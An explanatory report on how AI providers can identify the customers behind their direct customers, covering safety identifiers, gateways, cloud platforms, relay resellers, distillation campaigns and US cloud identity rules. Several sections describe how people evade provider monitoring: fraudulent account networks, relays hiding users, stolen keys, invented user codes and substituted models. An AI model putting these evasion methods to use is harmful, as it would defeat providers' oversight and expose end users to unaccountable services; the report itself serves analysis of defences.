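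Such terms give a deployer good reason to control its users but let it choose how. A flow-down clause more specifically requires a direct customer to impose the provider's rules on its own customers, usually through its contracts with them. The difference grows with the length of the chain. If every contract between Anthropic and the tutoring app contained a flow-down clause, the app maker would have to follow Anthropic's rules without ever dealing with Anthropic. If the contracts only assigned responsibility, the gateway would answer to AWS for the app maker's conduct and could decide what to tell the app maker.

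An authorised reseller can achieve the same result by passing on the provider's own contract. Carahsoft, which sells software to American government agencies, gives its buyers a version of OpenAI's customer agreement, so an agency accepts OpenAI's terms even though it pays Carahsoft.

Providers also set some rules for how deployers treat their users. Anthropic requires safeguards suited to the users' age and a notice that the product runs on AI. OpenAI's policies require deployers to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also told Harding that companies whose products target children must get parental consent and follow American law on children's online privacy where it applies.

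A deployer could follow all of these rules without telling the provider who its users are. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement requires accurate and current account information, but only about the customer itself. FoloToy could have met that requirement without reporting how many bears it had sold or in which countries.

A provider can ask a deployer about its customers, as a correspondent bank asks a respondent bank, and can close the deployer's account if the answer is inadequate. A respondent bank can consult its customer files, but a toymaker that sells talking teddy bears online may have only a delivery address, and the person at that address is probably not the child who uses the toy.

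## How can a provider see past its direct customer?

Every request an app sends to a model carries some information about the app and its users, regardless of what the deployer wrote on the sign-up form. A provider that receives these requests directly can often work out what the app does. It can also tell end users apart if the deployer sends a code for each one, though it seldom learns their names. If a cloud platform runs the model, the provider may receive none of this information.

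### The idea in 2020

Before ChatGPT existed, Javadi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed that AI providers search their usage records for signs of misuse. Providers were then selling ready-made services for tasks such as translation and face recognition, which a customer could start using after a few clicks. They had little contact with their customers, but they already counted requests because they charged for each one.

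With face recognition as their main example, they listed five indicators:

- a high rate of face-detection requests, which may mean that the customer is watching a whole population
- a large number of faces in one image, which may mean that it is analysing crowds
- a large number of different faces over time, another possible sign of mass surveillance
- repeated searches for the same person, which may mean that it is tracking someone
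- objects on a watch list, such as placards, which may mean that it is screening protests

They also proposed comparing each customer's traffic with its own past traffic and with other customers', to catch kinds of misuse nobody foresaw. A sudden jump in face searches would not prove misuse, but it would give the provider a reason to ask questions.

The paper proposes a concept and reports no trial, so it doesn't show how often the indicators would be right. It does explain why providers might hesitate to use them. Customers may object to being watched. Under EU data protection law, a provider that analyses personal data to detect misuse becomes responsible for that analysis. For sensitive data, it would probably need people's explicit consent, but it could not find out whom to ask without first processing the data. EU law also protected passive hosting companies from liability for illegal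 material they did not know about. If that protection covered AI services at all, active monitoring might forfeit it, so providers might prefer to "play dumb". Monitoring also uses computing power and storage, and someone would have to test whether the indicators were accurate.

All five indicators describe the direct customer. A high request rate might be informative for a surveillance company, but for a coding assistant with 10,000 subscribers it may only reflect the product's popularity.

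### One request, three routes

Suppose the maker of the tutoring app has its own account with Anthropic. The app maker knows the student's name, email address and IP address. When the student asks about photosynthesis, the question goes to the app maker's server. The server adds the earlier conversation and the app's standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which tell the model to be a patient biology tutor. It may also add a code that stands for the student. It sends everything to Anthropic with a key that identifies the app maker's account.

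Anthropic receives the text, the code if there is one, the time and the internet address of the app maker's server. It does not receive the student's name or internet address unless the student types them into the chat. The model's answer goes back to the app maker's server, which can filter, store or display it, and Anthropic does not learn which it does.

If a gateway holds the Anthropic account, Anthropic still receives the instructions and the question, because the model cannot answer without them. But the payment details and server address it sees are the gateway's, and it receives the student's code only if the gateway forwards it.

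On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs copies of the models in accounts that the providers cannot enter, so providers have no access to logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The data sharing that InfoQ reported for Claude Fable 5 was a brief exception that AWS has since dropped. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, but Anthropic does not receive the content.

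| Information | App maker has an Anthropic account | Gateway has an Anthropic account | App maker uses Claude on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Anthropic sees the app maker's | Anthropic sees the gateway's | AWS holds the app maker's |
| Instructions and conversation | Reach Anthropic | Reach Anthropic | Reach AWS only |
| Code for the student | Reaches Anthropic if the app maker sends it | Reaches Anthropic if the gateway also forwards it | Reaches AWS at most |
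| Internet address | App maker's server | Gateway's server | App maker's server, visible to AWS |
| Student's name | Stays with the app maker | Stays with the app maker | Stays with the app maker |

A version of the AWS service terms archived by ConductAtlas allows AWS to give a model's provider usage information that leaves out the customer's content. Anthropic, for example, might learn that a customer's usage had tripled, but not why.

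AWS therefore does most of the monitoring on Bedrock. If its systems detect a possible violation, AWS may email the account holder to ask how it is using the service, and may suspend an account that doesn't reply. This resembles a correspondent bank's request for information. In the longer chain, where the app maker buys from a gateway that buys from AWS, the email would go to the gateway.

AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product for which Anthropic handles stored data as it does for direct customers, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. How much a provider can see therefore depends more on who runs the model than on who bills the customer. The published rules for Google's cloud conflict. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share Fable 5 prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but according to Anthropic's page,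 the stored data stays with Google. One of the two is probably out of date.

Some intermediaries pass on very little by design. The search company DuckDuckGo offers a chat service, Duck.ai, that sends people's questions to several providers' models. DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?* lists the details that go to OpenAI and Anthropic with a request: the date, the user's time zone and preferred units of measurement. The list includes no user identifier, so the provider would be unable to tell whether two questions came from one person or two.

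### Codes for end users

OpenAI calls an end-user code a safety identifier. The deployer puts it in the `safety_identifier` field, which replaced an older field named `user`. Anthropic's equivalent is a `user_id` inside the optional `metadata` field. Neither company requires the code. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it for products where individual users interact with a model, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves the choice to the deployer.

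Both companies ask deployers not to send names or email addresses. They suggest sending a hash instead. A hash is a string of characters produced by a formula that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. A deployer can hash each subscriber's email address and keep a record of which hash belongs to whom. The provider sees only which requests came from the same person. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI accepts a session code, which presumably changes when the visitor comes back.

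If each request carries a code for the subscriber who sent it, the provider can block the one harmful subscriber to the coding assistant without affecting the other 9,999. The provider groups requests by code, reviews each group as a whole, and blocks the code linked to harmful use. The deployer can then look up the subscriber and close the account.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. If the deployer has sent codes identifying its users, OpenAI can block a single code in a clear case, but it currently cannot lift such a block. For now, it uses these individual blocks for suspicious biology and chemistry requests.

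OpenAI has a similar rule for models with strong hacking abilities. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, a deployer that sends no codes may temporarily lose access for all its users. If the deployer sends codes, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. An honest deployer therefore has a good commercial reason to send codes, even though they are optional.

Gateways can preserve this separation. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how the web-hosting company's gateway copies the identifier the app maker supplies into the right field for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If one provider's service fails and the request goes to another, the identifier goes with it. AWS handles requests to models on Bedrock, though, so Anthropic doesn't necessarily see the identifiers sent with them.

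OpenRouter, another gateway, never forwards the app maker's original code for a user. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter mixes that code into a new hash and sends the hash, according to its *User Tracking*. If the app maker supplies no code, all its users share one identity, so one person's behaviour can get the whole app blocked.

Every such scheme is weak because the deployer makes up the codes and the provider cannot check them. If a careless deployer gives all its users the same code, blocking that code blocks all of them. If it generates a new code for every request, the provider cannot link requests from the same user. OpenRouter warns its customers against using random strings that change between requests. A blocked user may also open a second account with the app and get a new code, so OpenAI asks deployers to prevent that.

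A dishonest deployer can invent users. It could spread its own harmful requests over thousands of codes, and losing a few of them would not hinder it. A provider might notice that a supposed subscription product has 10,000 users who each appear only once, but that clue would come from the traffic, not the codes themselves. Codes do little against such a deployer and are most useful when an honest deployer has a harmful user.

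Even accurate codes usually identify a user within only one product. Someone banned from one coding assistant will probably have a different code at the next, particularly if the deployers hash their own account numbers instead of email addresses.

### What the text reveals

A deployer's standing instructions may be the best description of its product that a provider gets. A toymaker can write "consumer electronics" on a sign-up form, but if it wants its toy bear to talk to a four-year-old in short, simple sentences, its instructions will probably have to mention a young child. The toymaker also has to rewrite the instructions when the product changes, but is unlikely to update the form. A provider could search for instructions that mention children or patients and compare them with what each customer declared.

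A developer's instructions to the model can also mislead the provider. A company that produces fraudulent investment pitches can tell the model that it is writing for a financial newsletter. A general-purpose assistant may have instructions that fit almost any use, and an app that only forwards prompts may have none. Instructions describe the product, so the provider can't learn anything about a particular user from them.

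A provider can learn more about users from their conversations. Javadi and colleagues had to infer a purpose from the number of faces in a picture, but people often tell a language model outright what they want. Providers scan this text with classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers by how harmful they appear. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its classifiers can detect only by comparing many requests. The need to compare requests is its main argument for storing all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days.

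The timing of requests provides a little more evidence. A tutoring app should be busiest after school, so a constant stream of requests through the night would suggest that a program is sending them. A sudden change in volume or subject may mean that someone has stolen the deployer's key. Anthropic has seen such thefts, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes them as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

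Contracts restrict what a company may look at, even on its own servers. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may store prompts for up to 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity, and its staff may read them. Customers that signed a master agreement instead of accepting the online terms are exempt by default. These are presumably the larger customers, so Google may look least closely at the deployers with the most end users.

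Anthropic is trying to get around this problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 and planned to introduce in phases from later that autumn. Customers will be able to keep the traffic records in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's software will analyse the records for signs of serious misuse and send warnings directly to the customer, without any Anthropic employee having to read anything. This should work well for an honest deployer, because the warning will reach the company that can identify the user. A dishonest deployer would receive a warning about itself, but Anthropic decides who is eligible and designed the scheme with large banks, retailers and similar companies, which should keep most such deployers out.

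### Harmful deployers that providers have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the clearest published case of a provider identifying a harmful business from its traffic. An operator was using Claude to run political influence networks on several social media platforms for several clients. Anthropic's investigators found it by analysing large volumes of conversations with classifiers, a tool named Clio that groups similar conversations, and a method that summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic banned the operator, so its clients could no longer benefit from Claude through it.

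The operator's clients bought campaigns rather than access to a model. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a deployer in the stricter sense, the maker of a Telegram bot that used AI models to help people carry out romance scams. The bot's users were the scammers, so blocking them individually would have made little sense. Anthropic acted to cut off access in all ten cases in its report and alerted the authorities where appropriate, according to Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale*.

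The end users can also be the victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and used an automated chatbot to draw the men in. OpenAI banned the network's accounts.

Providers choose which cases to publish and cannot count the ones they miss, so these reports don't show how much harmful deployment goes undetected. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that none of this misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of people using Claude's outputs to train a rival model. Stricter monitoring of those models may have deterred criminals,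 but Fable was also on general sale for less than three months of the period.

The provider's position in the chain matters here too. If the influence operator had used Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would have had no conversations to analyse, and finding the operation would have been up to AWS. (Networks of accounts that disguise their traffic are a harder problem, even for a provider that can read every prompt.)

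### Clues from outside the conversations

Payment and registration records help a provider connect accounts. If a banned deployer returns under a new company name but pays with the same card, the provider can notice. The provider can also check email addresses against what outsiders have published. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that two security firms had reported on. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The same comparison would work for a developer's account. Neither check would work if the developer used a gateway, because the provider would have only the gateway's card and email address on file.

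Network data are weaker evidence because many unrelated businesses rent servers from the same few companies. An IP address may show that two accounts share a machine, but it rarely shows where an app's users are.

App stores and shopping sites show details that the traffic may not, such as the age printed on a toy's box or the health claims made for an app. Anyone at OpenAI could have found Alilo's rabbit by reading its advertising. But a listing doesn't show which account the product uses, and many business tools have no public listing.

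Complaints can reveal harm that doesn't show up in a conversation. A patient who takes the wrong dose after using a medicines chatbot may never mention it to the chatbot. OpenAI advises deployers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person read the reports. But those reports go to the deployer, which has little incentive to forward them to the provider, and the patient may not know whose model the chatbot runs on. As with the Kumma bear, the provider may hear about the problem only when a consumer group or a journalist gets in touch.

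A provider that learns of a suspicious product in this way could trace it by having an employee buy the rabbit, say an unusual sentence to it and note the time. Finding that sentence in the provider's records would show that the rabbit used the provider's model and which account the request came through. The account might belong to a software contractor or a gateway, but the provider would then know whom to ask. The test would work only if someone had stored the traffic, and for a model on Bedrock, AWS would have to do the searching.

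## What happens when intermediaries are many or hide their customers?

A provider that traces a suspicious product to an intermediary's account usually needs the intermediary to identify the customer. Cloud platforms and gateways generally have the records but may have little reason to search them. Relays resell access without permission, so they have good reason to refuse.

### Cloud platforms, gateways and software suppliers

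In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), CNAS, a Washington think tank, sorts the clues in a stream of requests into four kinds: the content of the prompts, who holds and pays for the account, where on the internet the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. A provider has nearly all of these clues for a direct customer, but every lawful intermediary removes some of them.

On a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, the provider may lose all four, but the platform has them. CNAS doubts that platforms will always use them. A cloud company can sell any developer's models, so it loses less than Anthropic does if someone misuses or copies Claude. Its privacy promises limit what it may do with customers' data, and its security and sales teams may each hold only part of the evidence. Contracts between platforms and providers can also leave it unclear which of them should act.

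A gateway replaces the customer's account details and internet address with its own and also splits the customer's traffic among providers. If a customer sends 9,000 requests through a gateway that divides them equally among three providers, each provider receives 3,000, mixed with other customers' requests, and only the gateway can work out the customer's total. CNAS argues that gateways have little incentive to look for misuse, because they earn money from volume, and are not obliged to tell a provider who sent which requests. But a large gateway needs continued access to the providers' models, so it has a reason to answer their questions.

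Software suppliers hide their customers from the model developer by selling a finished product. Suppose a company sells booking software to 2,000 dental practices and adds an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI receives the conversations through one account and can't tell which practice each came from. The practices may not know whose model they are using. If a practice misuses the assistant, the supplier has to identify the practice and enforce its own contract with it.

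An honest supplier can also carry strangers' traffic without knowing it. In a summary of an investigation of the relay market, the software developer Simon Willison notes that some resellers route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots (Willison, 2026). The company behind such a chatbot would pass any identity check.

| Intermediary | What the provider loses sight of | Who can act against the next customer | Why it might cooperate |
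|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Often the prompts as well as the customer | The platform | Its contract with the provider |
| Gateway | The customer's account and address, and any requests sent to other providers | The gateway | It needs continued access to the models |
| Software supplier | Which client or user sent a request | The supplier | Its product depends on the model |
| Relay | The customer's identity and location | The relay | It has little reason to, since it sells concealment |

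Some companies run routing software themselves, such as the free program LiteLLM, instead of paying a gateway. If such a company uses its own accounts with the providers, each provider still has it as a direct customer but receives only part of its traffic, and no outside gateway has the rest.

### The relay market

Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow their models to be used in China, but six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.

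A relay, which Chinese users call a transfer station, pools many accounts and issues its own keys to customers. Willison points out that the most common programs for this are legitimate products for managing several accounts.

CNAS describes three layers. Free software handles keys and billing. Rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, pass the traffic along. Shops on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, sell the access, and the leading Claude reseller had made more than 50,000 sales. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) counts four layers, from the merchants who supply accounts to the developers who buy access. Most participants handle only one or two links in the chain, according to the researcher Zilan Qian, whose investigation Tom's Hardware summarised. A relay that sells wholesale to smaller resellers may therefore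 not know who the end users are.

The security company Team Cymru tried to count the relays by scanning the internet. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 in eight days of data and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no network hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down the market. Team Cymru counted servers rather than businesses. One reseller may run many servers, and since the software is free, some may belong to groups of friends sharing a subscription.

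Relays charge far less than the official prices. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts the discount at 70% to 90%. Lenhard, who writes for a fraud-prevention company, tracks 49 relays and found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest. Some relays use up free trial credits or share one subscription among many customers. Others pay with stolen cards, sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models, or quietly substitute a cheaper model.

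Nobody has published a survey of the buyers, but the available accounts suggest that most are ordinary users who use relays only to hide that they are in places where the models are not sold. Uren lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. According to the trade site Commsrisk, Qian argues that the Chinese AI companies accused of copying American models are a small part of a much larger market.

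In some cases the account holder is a victim. Criminals steal companies' keys and cloud passwords and use or sell the access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some thieves use the stolen access to run proxy services, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A provider that checks such an account will find a legitimate company and product, and the company can truthfully say it has never heard of the users.

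### The campaigns Anthropic traced

The best evidence of what relays can conceal comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude's answers this way. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies.

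| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What helped Anthropic identify it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

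Traffic spread over so many accounts need not look unusual in any one of them. Uren reports that a later campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If the accounts were equally active, each made about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer could easily make in a morning. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill.

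Anthropic says it exposed the three campaigns through traffic analysis, internet addresses, metadata and information from other companies. It does not mention any campaign that was caught by a check at sign-up. Its checks had evidently let many false customers through, and it later tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes that fraudsters exploited most often.

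Customer records still helped once the investigation began. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods. Anthropic's report also can't show how many fraudulent accounts its checks prevented, because rejected applicants leave no traffic to analyse.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in the matter. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three companies and three others in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Their advisory supports Anthropic's accusations, though the agencies may have relied partly on the providers' own data. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for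 comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### When the label names the wrong model

Relays can deceive their customers as well as the providers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models where the provider does not, use their own accounts, and do not reveal how requests reach the model. The definition excludes open gateways such as OpenRouter.

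The researchers started with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that had published their code and used language models through an API, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Anonymous operators ran 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

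Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models from each of three popular services. They sent each of the 24 combinations questions designed to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with those of known models. The method was right 96% of the time on six test set-ups whose models they had chosen themselves.

Of the 24 combinations, 11 (46%) failed the identity check because the answers most resembled those of a different model. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. The 11 failures were not all the same kind of fraud:

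- Four most resembled a larger or newer model from the company named on the label.
- Three most resembled another version of the right company's model, including two that seemed to leave out the step-by-step reasoning the customer had paid for.
- Four most resembled another company's model. Two services' "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model.

Only the last four would lead an investigator to the wrong company. All four matched models whose weights anyone can download, so the service could have run them on its own machines, in which case no developer would have a record of the request.

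A model could pass the identity check and still perform worse than it did through the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect the services had turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not predict better results.

The 46% applies only to the three services tested between September and December 2025. The researchers picked them partly for their popularity and do not extend the results to the other 14. Identifying a model from its answers is also probabilistic. But the test shows that customers of widely used services can't rely on the model name they are given. The newsletter Culpium's *AI Flash Boys, Pulling Wool, and China's Fight to Catch the US* describes providers that return a cheaper model's answer with data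 labelling it as the premium model's, so even a deployer that inspects this data may be misled.

Suppose a company builds a medical app on "GPT-5" from one of these services and the app gives a patient dangerous advice. The company could truthfully say that it believed it was using OpenAI's model. OpenAI would search its records and find nothing, and neither of them would be lying. Something similar might explain the Alilo rabbit, which its maker advertises as running on GPT-4o mini although OpenAI could find no sign of the company. One of the three services sold a "GPT-4o mini" that answered like Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. (There is no evidence that Alilo bought from a relay.)

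The reverse also happens, according to a second Anthropic report, from September 2026. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fake accounts to have Claude answer nearly 300,000 requests from customers of its own Kimi model in ten days (Südostschweiz, *KI-Firma Anthropic wirft chinesischen Rivalen Schummelei vor*, 2026). One user who thought Kimi would analyse it uploaded surveillance footage from places that included the surroundings of Chinese army sites. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of diverting requests in a similar way.

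A business that had built a product on Kimi would have named Moonshot as its provider if asked. Its users' requests could still have reached Anthropic, which would have had no reason to expect them and no contract with anyone who disclosed their role in the chain.

### Can KYCC work without the intermediary's help?

A relay may have the records a provider needs. Markovic reports that the latest version of sub2api, the most common relay program in Team Cymru's first count, includes user accounts, separate billing for each user and a tool for auditing prompts. An operator who uses these features could tell customers apart and read each one's prompts. The provider can't get those records because the operator's business depends on withholding them.

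The main weakness of KYCC is that it depends on the intermediary's cooperation, so it works least well where the intermediary profits from concealment. Losing its correspondent would seriously harm a respondent bank, but a relay expects to lose accounts. CNAS found that CloseAI, which calls itself Asia's largest enterprise relay platform, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses.

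The intermediary's motives matter more for some kinds of misuse than for others. CNAS points out that a relay, like a gateway, has to forward the prompts, so the provider can refuse a request for help making a weapon without knowing who sent it. The provider needs the customer's identity more when requests look harmless individually, as distillation requests often do, or when it wants to keep a banned person from coming back.

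Relays are also hard to act against because most of their customers are probably harmless. Closing a relay's account cuts off students along with anyone copying the model. The American agencies suggest a subtler measure, slightly altering answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. With a relay, this could happen to most of the users even if the provider were right to suspect the account.

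Many of those harmless customers use relays because the providers' own restrictions prevent them from buying Claude or GPT where they live, much as some payments took longer routes after banks' de-risking. Distillers can hide among them. Zhang and colleagues recommend cheaper academic access, and collaborations in which a co-author in a permitted country runs the queries, as far as export controls allow. If fewer honest customers used relays, the relays would earn less and distillers would find it harder to hide.

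### What checks can still do

The usual reply is that checks are worth having even if they miss some people, because they raise costs and reduce the number who can evade them. The added cost grows with the number of accounts. If a stricter check added $10 to the cost of an account, an honest developer would hardly notice, but a network of 20,000 accounts would pay $200,000, plus $10 for each replacement. That might make a small reseller give up, but a relay can spread the expense over its customers, and a large AI company can afford it.

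Higher costs do not yet appear to have shrunk the market. The identity-software company Okta reports that Anthropic said in April 2026 it would ask some new customers for a government-issued document and a live selfie. The campaign attributed to Alibaba began the same month. Between May and July, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). A congressional committee had already found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through proxies and resellers after American developers tightened their controls, according to the security association ASIS International.

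Relay prices also stayed very low in the summer of 2026, and a serious shortage of accounts should have raised them. But prices are an imperfect measure, because a relay can keep them low by substituting a cheap model or using stolen keys, even if genuine accounts become expensive. Nor does anyone know how large the campaigns would have been without the new checks. The evidence supports Uren's view that the market adapts to enforcement, but it can't show that enforcement achieves nothing.

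There is a stronger case for using these checks to narrow the search for relays. If cloud platforms and open gateways can identify their customers on request, a provider can quickly rule out most of the traffic that passes through them. An account that sends requests for hundreds of unrelated purposes, and whose holder can't explain them, then stands out as a probable relay. Outsiders can help too. Team Cymru gave the affected providers the internet addresses of the relays it found, which they can compare with their own records.

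Cooperation among lawful companies would also make it harder to hide a campaign by splitting it between them. CNAS proposes that providers, cloud platforms and gateways share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, much as technology companies share fingerprints of terrorist images. Three companies that found the same fingerprints would know they were probably receiving parts of one campaign, without showing each other the text. They could all then block it, though they would not learn who was behind it.

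Relays hardly matter for many harmful products. A careless company building a medicines chatbot in Ohio has no need to hide and can open an account with a provider in minutes. A relay's 90% discount might tempt it, but it would have to trust an anonymous seller with its patients' conversations and accept that the service might close without warning. If the company buys from the provider or a lawful gateway instead, someone can ask what it is building and expect an answer.

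## Does any law require providers to identify downstream customers?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union generally requires AI providers to identify their customers' customers. The closest measure is a US proposal from January 2024 that would require foreign resellers of cloud computing to verify their own customers. The US government has not adopted it, and it probably would not cover ordinary API access to a model. But sanctions and export controls restrict who may receive some services, so a provider can break the law by serving a downstream customer it doesn't know about.

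### Four different duties

Suppose a company in Ohio builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines on an OpenAI model and sells it to clinics. A law could require OpenAI to identify the company, which is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, or to identify the clinics, which is a know-your-customer's-customer (KYCC) check. It could also require OpenAI to tell the company how the model works, or to tell a regulator if the chatbot contributes to a patient's death. OpenAI could fully document the model and report every incident it hears about without learning which clinics use the chatbot, even though people tend to discuss all four requirements as "transparency".

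| Duty | Who gives information to whom | Nearest example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify direct customers | Customer to provider | US cloud proposal | Not adopted |
| Identify second-tier customers | Second-tier customer to reseller | Reseller rules in the US cloud proposal | Not adopted |
| Inform downstream companies | Provider to deployer | EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force |
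| Report incidents | Provider to regulator | EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force |

### The American proposal on cloud customers

Hackers often rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators arrive. If they rent through a foreign reseller that keeps poor records, the police may never learn who they were. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed customer checks as a remedy in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

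The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power, storage and networks. Each American seller would need a written programme for identifying its customers. The seller would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, the people who control a customer or own at least 25% of it. Sellers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

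American resellers would have the same duties as the cloud companies that supply them. Foreign resellers are harder to regulate from Washington, so the proposal works through their suppliers. If a reseller in Singapore rents servers from AWS and sublets them to a software firm in Vietnam, the rules would apply as follows:

1. The reseller identifies the Vietnamese firm and its owners under a programme that meets the American minimum standards.
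2. AWS deals with the reseller only if it has such a programme, and gives Commerce a copy within ten days of a request.
3. AWS reports to Commerce on the reseller's programme and certifies every year that the reseller has updated it.
4. If AWS receives evidence that the reseller is not carrying out the programme, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

As in correspondent banking, the reseller in Singapore would check its own customers, so it would not normally give AWS the Vietnamese firm's name. The proposal makes an exception for foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reseller would have to report each of these customers to AWS, which would pass the report to Commerce.

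None of the required information concerns the customer's product, so the Vietnamese firm's file would look the same whether it was building a medicines chatbot or a tool for writing fraudulent letters. The Ohio company would have to supply its details, but the seller would not have to verify them unless a foreign owner was involved or the company resold its access abroad.

Some companies and groups that commented on an earlier outline of the rules doubted that they would work, because capable criminals know how to get past identity checks. Most expected substantial costs. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, supported the aim but argued that flaws in the proposed solutions would make them ineffective. The relay market suggests that determined buyers can get past such checks, as the critics argued, but a record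 of who rented a server could still help the police identify careless ones.

### Would it cover access to a model?

The proposed definition covers only services that let the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined", such as a rented server on which the customer can install almost anything. Ordinary model access appears to fall outside the definition, because someone who sends questions to Claude through an API is using software that Anthropic chose and runs.

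But the bureau wanted a broad reading, and said the definition would capture content delivery networks and proxy services, whose customers don't obviously install their own software either. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the rule would apply to anyone who resells a cloud company's computing capacity. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* goes further, presenting the rule as a concern for gateways and API platforms, but VOVE ID is a vendor with an interest in wide coverage. A company that lets customers run their own code or host their own models would be more clearly covered than one that only answers prompts.

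### What became of the proposal

Commerce took comments on the proposed cloud rule until April 2024 and has not issued a final rule. Because Commerce classed the proposal as significant, a final version would normally need White House review. On 4 December 2026, the rule was not on the government's public list of rules awaiting that review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. It is also not among the three main actions planned for the bureau in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year. The proposal seems dormant, though Commerce may never have formally withdrawn it.

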